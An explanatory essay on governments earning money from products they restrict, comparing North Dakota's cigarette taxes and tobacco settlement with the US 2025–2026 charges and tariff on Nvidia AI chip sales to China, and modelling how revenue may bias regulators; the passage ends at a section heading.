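# When governments profit from the technology they are supposed to restrict

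## How a government comes to earn money from what it restricts

Many governments earn money from products whose sale they also restrict. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling are long-standing examples, and in January 2026 the United States added a charge on advanced computer chips bound for China. A government in this position has reasons both to limit the trade and to keep it going.

North Dakota earns money from cigarettes while helping smokers quit. The North Dakota Office of State Tax Commissioner collects 2.2 cents on each cigarette, or 44 cents on a pack of twenty. North Dakota Health and Human Services runs NDQuits, a free service that counsels smokers and gives nicotine patches, gum or lozenges to those whose insurance does not cover them. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, puts the state's sales in fiscal 2025 at 30.1 million packs and its cigarette tax revenue at $13.3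 million. The state loses $440,000 in tax for every million packs that North Dakotans give up.

North Dakota has a second income from smoking. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the largest American cigarette makers settled the claims of 46 states by promising them yearly payments without end. The payments rise with inflation and shrink when the companies' national sales fall below their 1997 level, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. In January 1999, a member of a state legislative committee asked the attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, whether the money would stop if virtually everyone in the country quit smoking. She confirmed that it would, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *1999 House Standing Committee Minutes*.

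She also told the committee that the payments follow national sales, so the state would collect its share even if no North Dakotan smoked. That limits the conflict a good deal. North Dakotans buy about 0.4 percent of the packs that American states tax, so if a local campaign against smoking succeeded, the state would lose cigarette tax revenue but almost none of its settlement money. A successful national campaign would reduce both, and would also shrink the funding for NDQuits, which the state pays for out of the settlement, according to *North Dakota*, a profile from the North American Quitline Consortium (NAQC).

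### The forms of a fiscal stake

A *fiscal stake* is money a government receives that rises or falls with sales of something it regulates. Money from a harmful product is not always a fiscal stake. The Cicero Institute's *North Dakota's Opioid Settlements* (2025) puts the state's receipts from opioid settlements at about $87.5 million over decades, a set sum that does not shrink when doctors prescribe fewer pills.

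Governments acquire fiscal stakes in several ways, most of them familiar. A less familiar one is the *revenue share*, a payment to government set as a percentage of a company's sales. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes an American example: in August 2025 the government announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from certain AI chips that Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, sold to China. (An announcement does not establish that anyone paid.)

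| Form | Example | Does the money rise with the quantity sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Excise tax | North Dakota's 44 cents on a pack of cigarettes | Yes, pack by pack |
| Licence fee | A bar's yearly fee for permission to serve alcohol | No, if the fee is flat; it rises only with the number of bars |
| Revenue share | The 15 percent of chip sales to China announced in 2025 | Yes, and with the price too |
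| Settlement payment | The cigarette makers' yearly payments to the states | Yes, with national sales |
| Auction receipt | Winning bids for the right to use radio spectrum | No, once the auction is over |
| Royalty | A percentage of the value of oil from an offshore lease | Yes, and with the oil price |
| State monopoly | A state lottery | Yes, through the lottery's profit |
| Equity stake | The Dutch state's share in the production of Groningen gas | Usually, through profits and dividends |

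Restriction directly costs the treasury money only when its revenue rises with sales. A flat licence fee brings in the same amount however much a bar sells, so shorter drinking hours don't reduce fee revenue unless bars go out of business. In an auction, the winner pays before serving any customers, so later restrictions don't reduce what the treasury has already received. But bidders pay for what they expect the government to let them do, so officials preparing an auction have a reason to promise few restrictions.

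A government can sometimes earn more by restricting a product. Excise revenue is the tax rate multiplied by the quantity sold, and the government chooses the rate. Suppose that a 10 percent rise in a cigarette tax cuts sales by 3 percent. Revenue then rises by nearly 7 percent (1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067), although people smoke less. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids uses this argument to support tax increases. According to its figures for fiscal 2025, New York, which charges $5.35 a pack, took in $715.8 million on 132.8 million packs, while Georgia, which charges 37 cents, took in $125.0 million on 336.8 million packs. The two states differ in population and habits, and some New Yorkers smoke cigarettes that the state never taxes, so the comparison does not measure the tax's effect on smoking. It does show that a state can collect more from a smaller market. Restrictions that impose no charge,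 such as an age limit, an advertising ban or the refusal of a licence, bring in no money to make up for the sales they prevent.

### Dependence, bribery and lobbying

A government may have a fiscal stake and be quite able to do without it. *Revenue dependence* means that a budget could not lose a fiscal stake without painful cuts or new taxes. The size of the stake is not enough to establish dependence. Truth Initiative's *Tobacco use in North Dakota 2023* (2023) estimates that the state took in $51 million from tobacco taxes and settlement payments in fiscal 2023. Judging whether North Dakota would struggle without that money requires looking at what happens when it falls short.

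When Missouri's payments from the tobacco settlement shrank, the state withheld money from its agencies, including more than $35 million from the departments of mental health, health and senior services, and social services, according to the Missouri Foundation for Health's *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Factsheet* (2016). The cuts affected a programme for people with asthma and payments to doctors and hospitals under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The shortfall came from a dispute over the settlement, not from smokers quitting, but a sudden fall in cigarette sales would have affected the budget in the same way.

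Fiscal stakes and revenue dependence differ from bribery, in which an official takes money in return for a decision and both sides commit a crime. The money from a fiscal stake goes to the public treasury, usually openly and under a law. It can affect decisions even when everyone is honest. For example, a budget director is doing the job properly by warning that a new restriction will cause a shortfall in next year's budget.

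Lobbying is also different, because the treasury earns nothing when a company tries to persuade officials. Lobbying and the prospect of revenue are easy to confuse in practice because both can encourage officials to loosen a restriction at the same time. Becher reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied intensely before the US government agreed in July 2025 to let the company resume sales to China of the H20, a chip with performance reduced to meet export limits. News of the 15 percent charge followed in August. An observer who sees only that a restriction loosened and that money was on offer cannot tell whether officials were swayed by the lobbying or the money, or had changed their minds about the danger.

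### Earmarks

Legislators often promise the money from a restricted product to a good cause through an *earmark*, a rule that reserves revenue for one purpose, such as schools. According to Tobacco Reporter's *New York Taxes Nicotine Pouches at 75% Under Enacted Budget*, New York's latest budget extends the state's 75 percent wholesale tobacco tax to nicotine pouches, and the state expects this to add $50 million a year to a health fund from fiscal 2028. The state's budget director calls the pouches a "public health concern", but the health fund will receive more money if people keep buying them.

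The tobacco settlement did not earmark the money for any purpose. At the 1999 hearing, a legislator asked whether North Dakota could spend its share on a dike in Grand Forks. Heitkamp answered that the state could spend it on whatever it liked, though she advised a separate account and a portion for public health. The legislature did set up a fund, under the North Dakota Century Code's *Tobacco settlement trust fund*. Some of the money now goes to enforcing the settlement, which protects the state's income from it. For 2025 to 2027, the legislature assigned $239,716 from its community health trust fund to the attorney general's enforcement costs.

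An earmark may help its cause less than voters expect, because earmarked money can replace other spending, a problem known as *fungibility*. Suppose a state spends $100 million of general taxes on schools, and a new lottery brings them another $30 million. If the legislature then cuts the general contribution to $80 million, schools have $110 million. They have gained only $10 million, even though every lottery dollar went to schools, and the other $20 million has in effect gone elsewhere. A state can also divert the earmarked money itself, which is easier to spot. NYPIRG (2023), a New York advocacy group, accuses the state of promising tobacco money to anti-smoking programmes and then moving it to other items.

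### Export licences and AI chips

Cigarettes harm mainly the people who smoke them and those nearby. Governments restrict exports for a different reason and through a different system. An *export licence* is government permission to send a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

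A company that wants to ship a controlled product applies to BIS. Under the regulation *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, BIS considers the product, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. According to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure, and BIS then records the final decision. The other departments have limited control over the outcome. Some of their officials told the auditors that BIS had removed licence conditions after everyone had agreed on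 them, without consulting anyone. BIS answered that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

Export licensing does not normally earn the US government money. Congress pays for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) through appropriations, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes. So the government gains no revenue from approving an export, apart from the ordinary tax on the company's profits.

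For the most sensitive goods and destinations, BIS applies a *presumption of denial*, a licensing rule under which it refuses applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. Observers disagree about how strict this is in practice. Some lawyers quoted by the Congressional Research Service describe it as "effectively barring" exports. A committee of the House of Representatives thought it was much weaker. According to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a law firm's summary of the committee's findings, the committee complained that BIS had approved too many applications involving companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that BIS regards as security risks. The committee wanted the presumption to mean refusal in nearly every case.

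BIS imposed export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened them a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that such chips help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly because they can be used to train AI models that improve the design and use of those weapons. BIS wrote that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. This is the *security rationale* for the controls, meaning the stated reason for restricting an export based on the harm a rival state could do with it.

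In January 2026 BIS relaxed the rule for part of this trade. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports from the United States to China of Nvidia's H200, and of chips with similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must, among other things, show that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, ship no more than half as many units to China as to users in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. More powerful chips stay under the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that a presumption of denial discourages companies from applying. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in a BIS press release that sales under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

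The government introduced the charge when it relaxed the restriction. President Trump put a 25 percent *Section 232 tariff* on these chips, which pass through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China. A Section 232 tariff is an import duty that the president may impose after a finding that imports threaten national security. A company that re-exports the goods can normally claim a refund of the duty, called *drawback*. If a government withholds drawback, a duty on goods that are only passing through works much like a charge on exporting them.

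### Three views of the conflict

One view is that the money undermines the restriction. Officials who stand to lose revenue will postpone a tighter rule or approve a sale they would once have refused, perhaps without realizing it. On this view, the problem grows as budgets come to depend on the money.

Others hold that charging for a restricted product can be sound policy. A charge reduces sales by raising the price, and it makes those who profit from the product help pay for the harm it causes. If the government would permit some sales anyway, the public may as well earn money from them.

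A third view is that the effect depends on how institutions are designed. The same fiscal stake may distort one agency's decisions but not another's, depending on who makes them and what the law lets them consider. Supporters of this view point to two devices. A *revenue-blind rule* legally bars a regulator from counting expected revenue as a reason for its decision. *Separation* gives revenue collection and safety regulation to different bodies.

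These views differ on facts as well as principle. One factual question is whether revenue has changed regulators' decisions in cases where lobbying and ordinary politics would not have produced the same result. Another is whether a revenue-blind rule or separation still holds when the treasury badly needs the money. The disagreement about charging is more fundamental because it depends on the kind of harm involved. A tax that leads a smoker to buy half as many cigarettes prevents much of the harm, and the revenue can pay for treating some of the rest. It is far less clear that 25 percent of a chip's price compensates anyone for what a rival army might do with the chip.

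## What the United States charged for AI chips sold to China

The US government twice sought a share of Nvidia's sales in China. In August 2025 it expected 15 percent of the revenue from the H20 chip, but Nvidia paid nothing. In December 2025 President Trump named a rate of 25 percent for the more powerful H200, to be collected through an import tariff that began in January 2026. *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026) reports that customs officials had assessed about $955 million in duties on chips of this class by early November. That is a tiny sum relative to the federal budget, but it is notable in principle because export licences normally bring in no revenue.

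### The 15 percent that Nvidia did not pay

In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from shipping the H20 chip to China. Nvidia sold none there in the quarter it reported that August, although its total revenue rose 56 percent to $46.7 billion (Fortune, 2025). By then the government had already reopened the trade, announcing that Nvidia and AMD would pay it 15 percent of the proceeds.

Press reports at the time described an agreement, but Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, told congressional investigators under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" of payment, as quoted in Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Teter had replied that Nvidia would not pay "because there's no regulation, no statute". He cited the Export Control Reform Act's ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. No regulation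 followed, and Nvidia made no payment on the H20s it shipped.

Nvidia shipped very few H20s. VectorShift, an AI software vendor that summarises companies' earnings calls, puts H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025 and says that large Chinese orders never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger competition within China. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so the company could easily have afforded the payment. Teter objected that the payment had no legal basis.

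His testimony covers only Nvidia and does not settle whether AMD paid. For Nvidia, it means that the government reopened the H20 trade expecting money and then let the trade continue without it. Anyone who treats the 15 percent as the price of the licences has to explain why the government did not insist on payment.

### How the rate became 25 percent

On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that "25% will be paid to the United ...". According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, he said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Benefiting taxpayers is an unusual reason for an export control. He may have meant wider economic gains, but the 25 percent was the most direct benefit to taxpayers.

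On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers how he and President Trump had negotiated the government's share of the company's chip sales to China. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes his testimony: "President Trump started at 50 percent." Huang thought that too high and suggested 15 percent, the rate the administration had already wanted for the H20. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he said. He added that Nvidia would have liked a lower rate but was glad of the chance to sell in China.

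Teter remembered the discussions a little differently. In Gooding's report of Teter's testimony, the president was "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent, and Huang explained the commercial consequences. The two accounts are compatible, since Huang could have answered the president's questions and also made a counter-offer. But in Teter's account the president consulted Huang and then set the rate himself, whereas the other account describes a negotiation.

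Both accounts are recollections from a year after the event, by people with an interest in how the arrangement looks. Huang repeatedly told the lawmakers that he could not recall important details and, Taylor reports, could not remember anyone taking notes in his Oval Office meetings. The White House has not published its own version.

The published testimony contains no attempt to relate the rate to the danger. A government that wanted a charge to reflect the harm from a chip would begin with at least a rough estimate of that harm. The questions that Teter recalled were about Nvidia's business. A seller asks such questions when deciding how much a customer will pay, although an official who wanted to keep the trade going for some other reason might ask them too.

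Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its best quarter. The government's share of those sales would have been $360 million at 15 percent, $600 million at 25 percent and $1.2 billion at 50 percent, assuming Nvidia sold as many chips at each rate. It might well have sold fewer at 50 percent.

### The rule and the tariff of January 2026

The president had announced a rate without a legal way to collect it. Two documents that took effect on January 15 provided one.

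The first was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States. Exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial. Because the H200 is made in Taiwan, a company that wants case-by-case review for sales to China has to bring the chips to the United States first instead of shipping them directly.

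The testing requirement also brings the chips through the United States. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter declared. The laboratory may test a representative sample. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and hold no financial interest in any party to the sale. Testing has a security purpose, since an exporter could otherwise pass off a faster chip as a permitted one. It also puts the chips where American customs officers can charge duty on them. BIS's summary of the rule does not list payment as a condition.

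The second document was Proclamation 11002, which the president signed on 14 January and which appeared in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It rests on the Secretary of Commerce's finding that chip imports threaten national security because the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it requires. The secretary sent his report to the president on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the 25 percent charge was announced. His department had not made the report public when White & Case analysed the measure in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

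The proclamation imposes a 25 percent duty, but two conditions exclude almost everything from it. Under the first, the duty applies only to chips, or products containing chips, whose total processing performance, as the government measures it, falls in one of two narrow ranges, 14,000 to 17,500 or 20,800 to 21,100. Each range also has limits on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. White & Case infer that the government meant to cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's H20, the chip on which the administration first wanted 15 percent, is much slower and falls below both ranges, so the duty does not apply to it.

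The duty also depends on how the chips will be used. An importer owes nothing on chips for American data centres, repairs or research in the United States, startups, consumer or civil industrial products, or the public sector, and the Secretary of Commerce may exempt other uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain. An importer therefore owes no duty on an H200 bound for a data centre in Texas, but owes 25 percent on an identical chip that stops in the United States for testing before continuing to China.

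Under these exemptions, importers paid little or none of the duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The figure gives an idea of how little of the American chip trade the tariff affects, but it does not measure the revenue the government gave up, because many of those products would fall outside the performance bands anyway.

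The exemption for data centres may not last. The proclamation told the Secretary of Commerce to report on that market by 1 July 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the department had still published nothing by late August. If the president ended the exemption, the tariff could raise far more money, but most of it would come from companies building data centres in the United States. The government's income from sales to China would stay the same.

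The proclamation also rules out drawback, which would let exporters reclaim the 25 percent tariff once the chips left for China. If drawback were allowed, the tariff would raise almost no revenue.

The duty applies to goods that an importer enters "for consumption", the customs term for releasing them into the American market. A company can also hold goods in a foreign trade zone, a site inside the country where duty is not due until the goods leave for that market. The proclamation fixes the chips' status when they enter a zone, so that nobody can lower the rate by altering them there, but it still describes the duty as charged on entry for consumption. Read literally, that might exempt chips that a laboratory tested inside a zone and an exporter sent straight on to China. White & Case nevertheless conclude that importing the chips for the required test triggers the tariff.

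Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees of Congress, describe the same route. In a letter of 12 November 2026 to the Secretary of Commerce (Senate Committee on Finance, 2026), they trace the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, through customs, where the government collects its 25 percent, and on to China under a BIS licence. They call the result an apparently unconstitutional export tax. Whether they are right depends on case law as well as on the route, but the economic effect is easier to judge, because the chips charged at customs are, for practical purposes, the same chips that are exported.

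### One shipment from Taiwan to China

Suppose that Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company for $30 million. (The numbers are invented.) The chips fly from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer files an entry with customs and declares their value. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* requires one tariff code for chips subject to the duty and others for chips that are too slow, too fast or bound for an exempt use. These H200s are subject to the duty, so customs charges 25 percent of their declared value. A laboratory then tests a sample, and if BIS has granted the licence, the chips fly on to China. The importer cannot reclaim the duty.

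The charge depends on the declared import value, which may differ from the $30 million that the Chinese company pays. American customs law normally starts from the price in the sale that brought the goods to the United States. If Nvidia buys finished chips from its manufacturers and imports them itself, that price could be well below what it charges its own customer. If customs officials treat the sale to the Chinese company as the relevant one, the import value could be close to the full price. The difference matters a great deal to the treasury:

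| Declared import value | Duty at 25 percent | Duty as a share of the $30 million sale |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $7.5 million | 25 percent |
| $20 million | $5 million | 16.7 percent |
| $10 million | $2.5 million | 8.3 percent |

The president promised roughly the amount in the first row. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government receives that much because, as Taylor points out, no department has published the valuations.

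Huang told lawmakers that the 25 percent is "not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement", and described it as a regulation. He is right in a narrow sense that it is not a revenue share, because the tariff is a percentage of the import value declared by the importer. It raises as much as a 25 percent revenue share only when that value equals the sale price. But the government still has a fiscal stake in the sales, because it collects more duty for each additional H200 that goes to China by this route.

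Nvidia could recover some of the duty by raising its prices in China, and its customers would probably pay if they had no good alternative. The more easily customers can switch to Chinese chips, the more of the duty Nvidia has to absorb.

### What the tariff raised

For much of 2026 the United States had almost no sales to tax. According to Taylor, Nvidia's filings show no licensed sales to China through April and very few over the summer. One obstacle was China's own import licensing. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China admits H200s only under licences it grants case by case, and that the first deliveries under those licences did not arrive until August. That month Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

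The forecast was too cautious. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion.

Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecasts. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government had approved that many within six months, so American permission was not the constraint. The treasury earns nothing from an approval until somebody imports the chips, which depends on Nvidia, its customers and the Chinese government.

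The best available figure for the tariff's yield is Taylor's $955 million. Taylor, a former Department of Homeland Security official and a fierce critic of the president, takes it from Customs and Border Protection's published trade statistics. He describes it as the tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November. An assessed duty is the amount customs calculates that an importer owes. Later corrections can change it, so the figure may differ from what the government received.

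The $955 million is also not a figure for Nvidia alone. Taylor attributes between $600 million and $820 million to the company's sales in China. The lower number is 25 percent of the $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter, assuming the import value equalled the sale price. At 25 percent, $955 million implies imports worth about $3.8 billion, or $1.4 billion more than Nvidia's reported sales. Some of the gap may be AMD's chips, and some may be chips that had reached the United States but that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold. The small summer sales would account for a little more. Other importers may also have brought in chips of this class without qualifying for an exemption. A breakdown by company and destination would settle the matter, but Taylor found none.

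Even the full $955 million is small beside other federal income. The government collected $287 billion in customs duties, taxes and fees in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond note *How Much Revenue Has Been Raised by Tariffs So Far?* (Azzimonti, Titcomb and O'Trakoun, 2026). The chip duties equal a third of one percent of that total. USAFacts' *How much revenue does the federal government collect from tariffs?* puts customs duties at $163 billion for the first nine months of fiscal 2026, or nearly $600 million a day. At that pace, the government collects in less than two days as much as the chip tariff had raised by early November.

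The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated early on that the charge would bring in $6.5 billion, about 0.13 percent of federal tax revenue. The duties assessed by early November come to about 15 percent of that forecast, or roughly 0.02 percent of federal tax revenue.

The federal government therefore does not depend on this money under the definition of revenue dependence. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, the tariff lost its main source of revenue, but Congress did not have to cut a programme or raise a tax to replace it. A state that funds its health services with tobacco money is much more vulnerable to losing that revenue.

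The potential revenue is considerably larger than the revenue so far. Huang told lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia has left behind is worth about $100 billion a year, according to Cameron. A 25 percent share would be $25 billion, or about half a percent of federal tax revenue. Huang wants to sell in China, and Nvidia could reach such sales only if the United States licensed much better chips and China let them in. Huang also said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government allowed sales of its newer Blackwell chips and asked for the same 25 percent. An official deciding whether to allow those sales would be weighing far more than $955 million in potential revenue.

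The president has also talked about taking an equity stake in Nvidia. "You know, maybe I should do it," he told the *New York Post* in December 2026, though White House officials had not yet raised the idea with the company. Such a stake would rise in value with Nvidia's profits, including those from China, and would give the government a second financial interest in chip sales to China.

### Where the money went

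Customs duties ordinarily go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how to spend them. None of the proclamation's eleven clauses earmarks the money for export enforcement, chip research or any other purpose, so the usual arrangement should apply.

Taylor found no published account from the White House, the Commerce Department or the Treasury of how much the government had collected from the chip sales or where the money had gone. The only public trace he found was a single line in the customs statistics. Congress has not provided this information either. Congressional investigators questioned Huang for nearly twelve hours, but by Taylor's reading of the 253-page transcript, none of them asked how much Nvidia had paid.

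Taylor wonders whether the president has redirected the money to his own projects, but offers no evidence that he has. His suspicion is based on a different sum, $300 million from a settlement with TikTok, which Vice President Vance said the administration had used for the president's building projects in Washington. The lack of an account of the chip duties is a good reason to ask for one, but it is equally consistent with the money having gone to the Treasury like all other duties.

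Wyden and Neal have written to the Commerce Department asking it to keep its records of the tariff investigation, Nvidia's licence applications and its communications with the company. Their request also covers the December 2025 report on which the tariff is based, which they say the secretary "allegedly transmitted" to the president.

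## The case that revenue undermines the restriction

Critics of the chip charge argue that if the H20 and the H200 are safe to sell to China, Nvidia should not have to pay for permission. If the chips are dangerous, they say, the charge does not reduce the danger, because the Chinese buyer gets the same chip whatever share of its price goes to the US Treasury.

In August 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the government should prohibit sales that threaten security, not make money from them. He said that charging made American principles look "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, told the same newsletter that the deal looked like a "quid pro quo that doesn't belong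 in national security".

Some of the critics were Republicans or had worked for President Trump. Liza Tobin, China director of the National Security Council in his first term, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the government was "basically putting" the restrictions "up for sale". The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, worried more about setting a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses", as he put it in a statement printed by Axios (2025). Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) also argued that the precedent mattered more than the H20 and its AMD equivalent, neither of which was a cutting-edge chip.

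The administration took both sides of this dilemma. The president called the H20 "obsolete", yet said he had asked Huang for money because "I'm giving you a release" from the restriction. If the chip was obsolete, Nvidia was to pay for an exemption from a rule that served little purpose. The H200 raised the opposite problem. Rep. Amo's office pointed out in a press release that the president approved those sales hours after the Justice Department had stressed the need to keep such chips from China. American Action Forum's *Trump’s Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* accepts that loosening the controls could be sound policy, but argues that the payment casts doubt on the security reasons given for it.

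The dilemma has a logical gap, though, because danger comes in degrees, and a government may reasonably permit some sales of a product that does some harm. A critic who accepts this must instead argue that a government that earns money from the sales will permit too many of them. Representatives Gabe Amo and Gregory Meeks argued this in a January 2026 letter published by Amo's office. They wrote that the 25 percent charge creates "a perverse incentive for more chips to be approved" than national security warrants.

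### A model of the incentive

Suppose a government decides how many units, *q*, of a restricted product to permit. Each additional unit brings the country some benefit, B'(q), and does it some harm, H'(q). A careful government permits sales until the next unit would do more harm than good. If B' = 100 − q and H' = q, it permits 50 units.

Now add a charge of *r* on each unit. If the seller is a domestic company that bears the charge itself, the charge only moves money from the company to the treasury, so the country is no richer. But officials may care more about a dollar in the treasury than about a dollar in the company's accounts. Let *w* stand for that extra weight. The government then permits sales up to the point where

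B'(q) + w·r = H'(q)

With a charge of 20 and a weight of 0.5, the condition becomes 100 − q + 10 = q, and the permitted quantity rises from 50 to 55. The fifty-fifth unit produces a benefit of 45 and harm of 55, but officials permit it because they count the revenue as worth another 10.

| Weight on revenue (*w*) | Units permitted | Revenue | Net loss to the country from the extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
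| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 1,020 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1,100 | 25 |
| 1 | 60 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 1,400 | 400 |

The charge does damage only when officials give weight to the revenue it raises. A government that ignores the money collects 1,000 and still permits the right quantity. The damage grows with the square of the weight, so it is very small when officials care slightly about revenue and large when they care a great deal.

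Governments can justifiably give some weight to revenue. Money from the charge can replace other taxes, which discourage work and investment, and if foreign buyers pay the charge, the country gains. The critics' complaint applies only when a government gives revenue more weight than these reasons justify.

The model also shows why the complaint is hard to prove. Officials might ignore revenue but sincerely believe that each unit is worth 10 more than the critics think. They would then solve 110 − q = q and also permit 55, so the quantity alone can't reveal whether revenue influenced the decision. Better evidence would come from a change in the charge while the benefits and dangers stayed the same. If officials tightened the limit after losing the revenue, the money had probably mattered.

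### Why officials would put weight on revenue

Public choice economists assume that officials pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan took this assumption to its limit by asking which taxes a citizen would allow if the government were going to extract as much money as it could. In their model, the government maximizes revenue because many people want larger programmes, staffs or salaries. No official needs to intend this result, just as no buyer or seller needs to intend the market price.

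Spending rules weaken this incentive but don't remove it. If the law requires officials to spend a fraction α of revenue R on public services, they have S = (1 − α)R left to use as they like. When α is 0.9, they control only ten cents of each extra dollar, but they still prefer more revenue to less.

A government that cared only about revenue would not always sell more than the right quantity. Suppose B' in the example is also what buyers will pay. With the charge fixed at 20, such a government would permit 80 units, where the last buyer's benefit just covers the charge. If it could also set the charge, it would behave like a monopolist, charging 50 and selling 50 units for revenue of 2,500. That matches the right quantity only because of the numbers in the example. If the harm rose three times as steeply, the right quantity would fall to 25, but the government would still sell 50. Its mistake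 is to ignore the harm, which may or may not lead it to sell too much. The American chip tariff, set at 25 percent, is closer to the case of the fixed charge.

Critics called this picture of politics implausible. Brennan replied in a 1998 foreword that the book models what might motivate officials and is not a full account of how politics works. He and Buchanan wanted rules that would protect citizens even from such a government, which is a reason to forbid some sources of revenue in advance instead of trusting officials to resist them. *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, describes a bill that takes this approach to export licence fees.

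*The Power to Tax* also notes that a government interested only in revenue need not distinguish between citizens and foreigners. Real governments do, because foreigners cannot vote, so a charge on exports is more tempting than most taxes if voters believe that foreigners pay it.

A second public-choice theory concerns the bargains behind a restriction. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays served both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted a day without legal competitors. Politicians could help the bootleggers while using the Baptists' arguments. *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists* (Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea to the lawsuits that led to the 1998 tobacco settlement. In its account, cigarette companies were the bootleggers, and health groups and health regulators were the Baptists. The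 paper adds a third group, the "televangelists", who preach like Baptists but expect a reward. These were the state attorneys general, who often wanted higher office, and the private lawyers who worked with them and earned more than $11 billion in fees.

Sincere opponents of a product limit how far a bargain can go, because they will not agree to anything that keeps the product selling. In this account, the televangelists instead accepted payments that gave the states an interest in future cigarette sales. Yandle and his co-authors think smoking should be an individual's choice and object to the settlement partly as a hidden tax on smokers, so their criticism doesn't depend on wanting fewer cigarettes sold.

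The theory fits chips only in part. The cigarette makers gained from restrictions that kept new competitors out, whereas Nvidia wants the restriction on its own product loosened. But the idea of the broker still applies. A broker is an official who speaks for public safety while negotiating a payment, and who can agree to terms that a committed opponent of the sales would reject.

### From a windfall to a necessity

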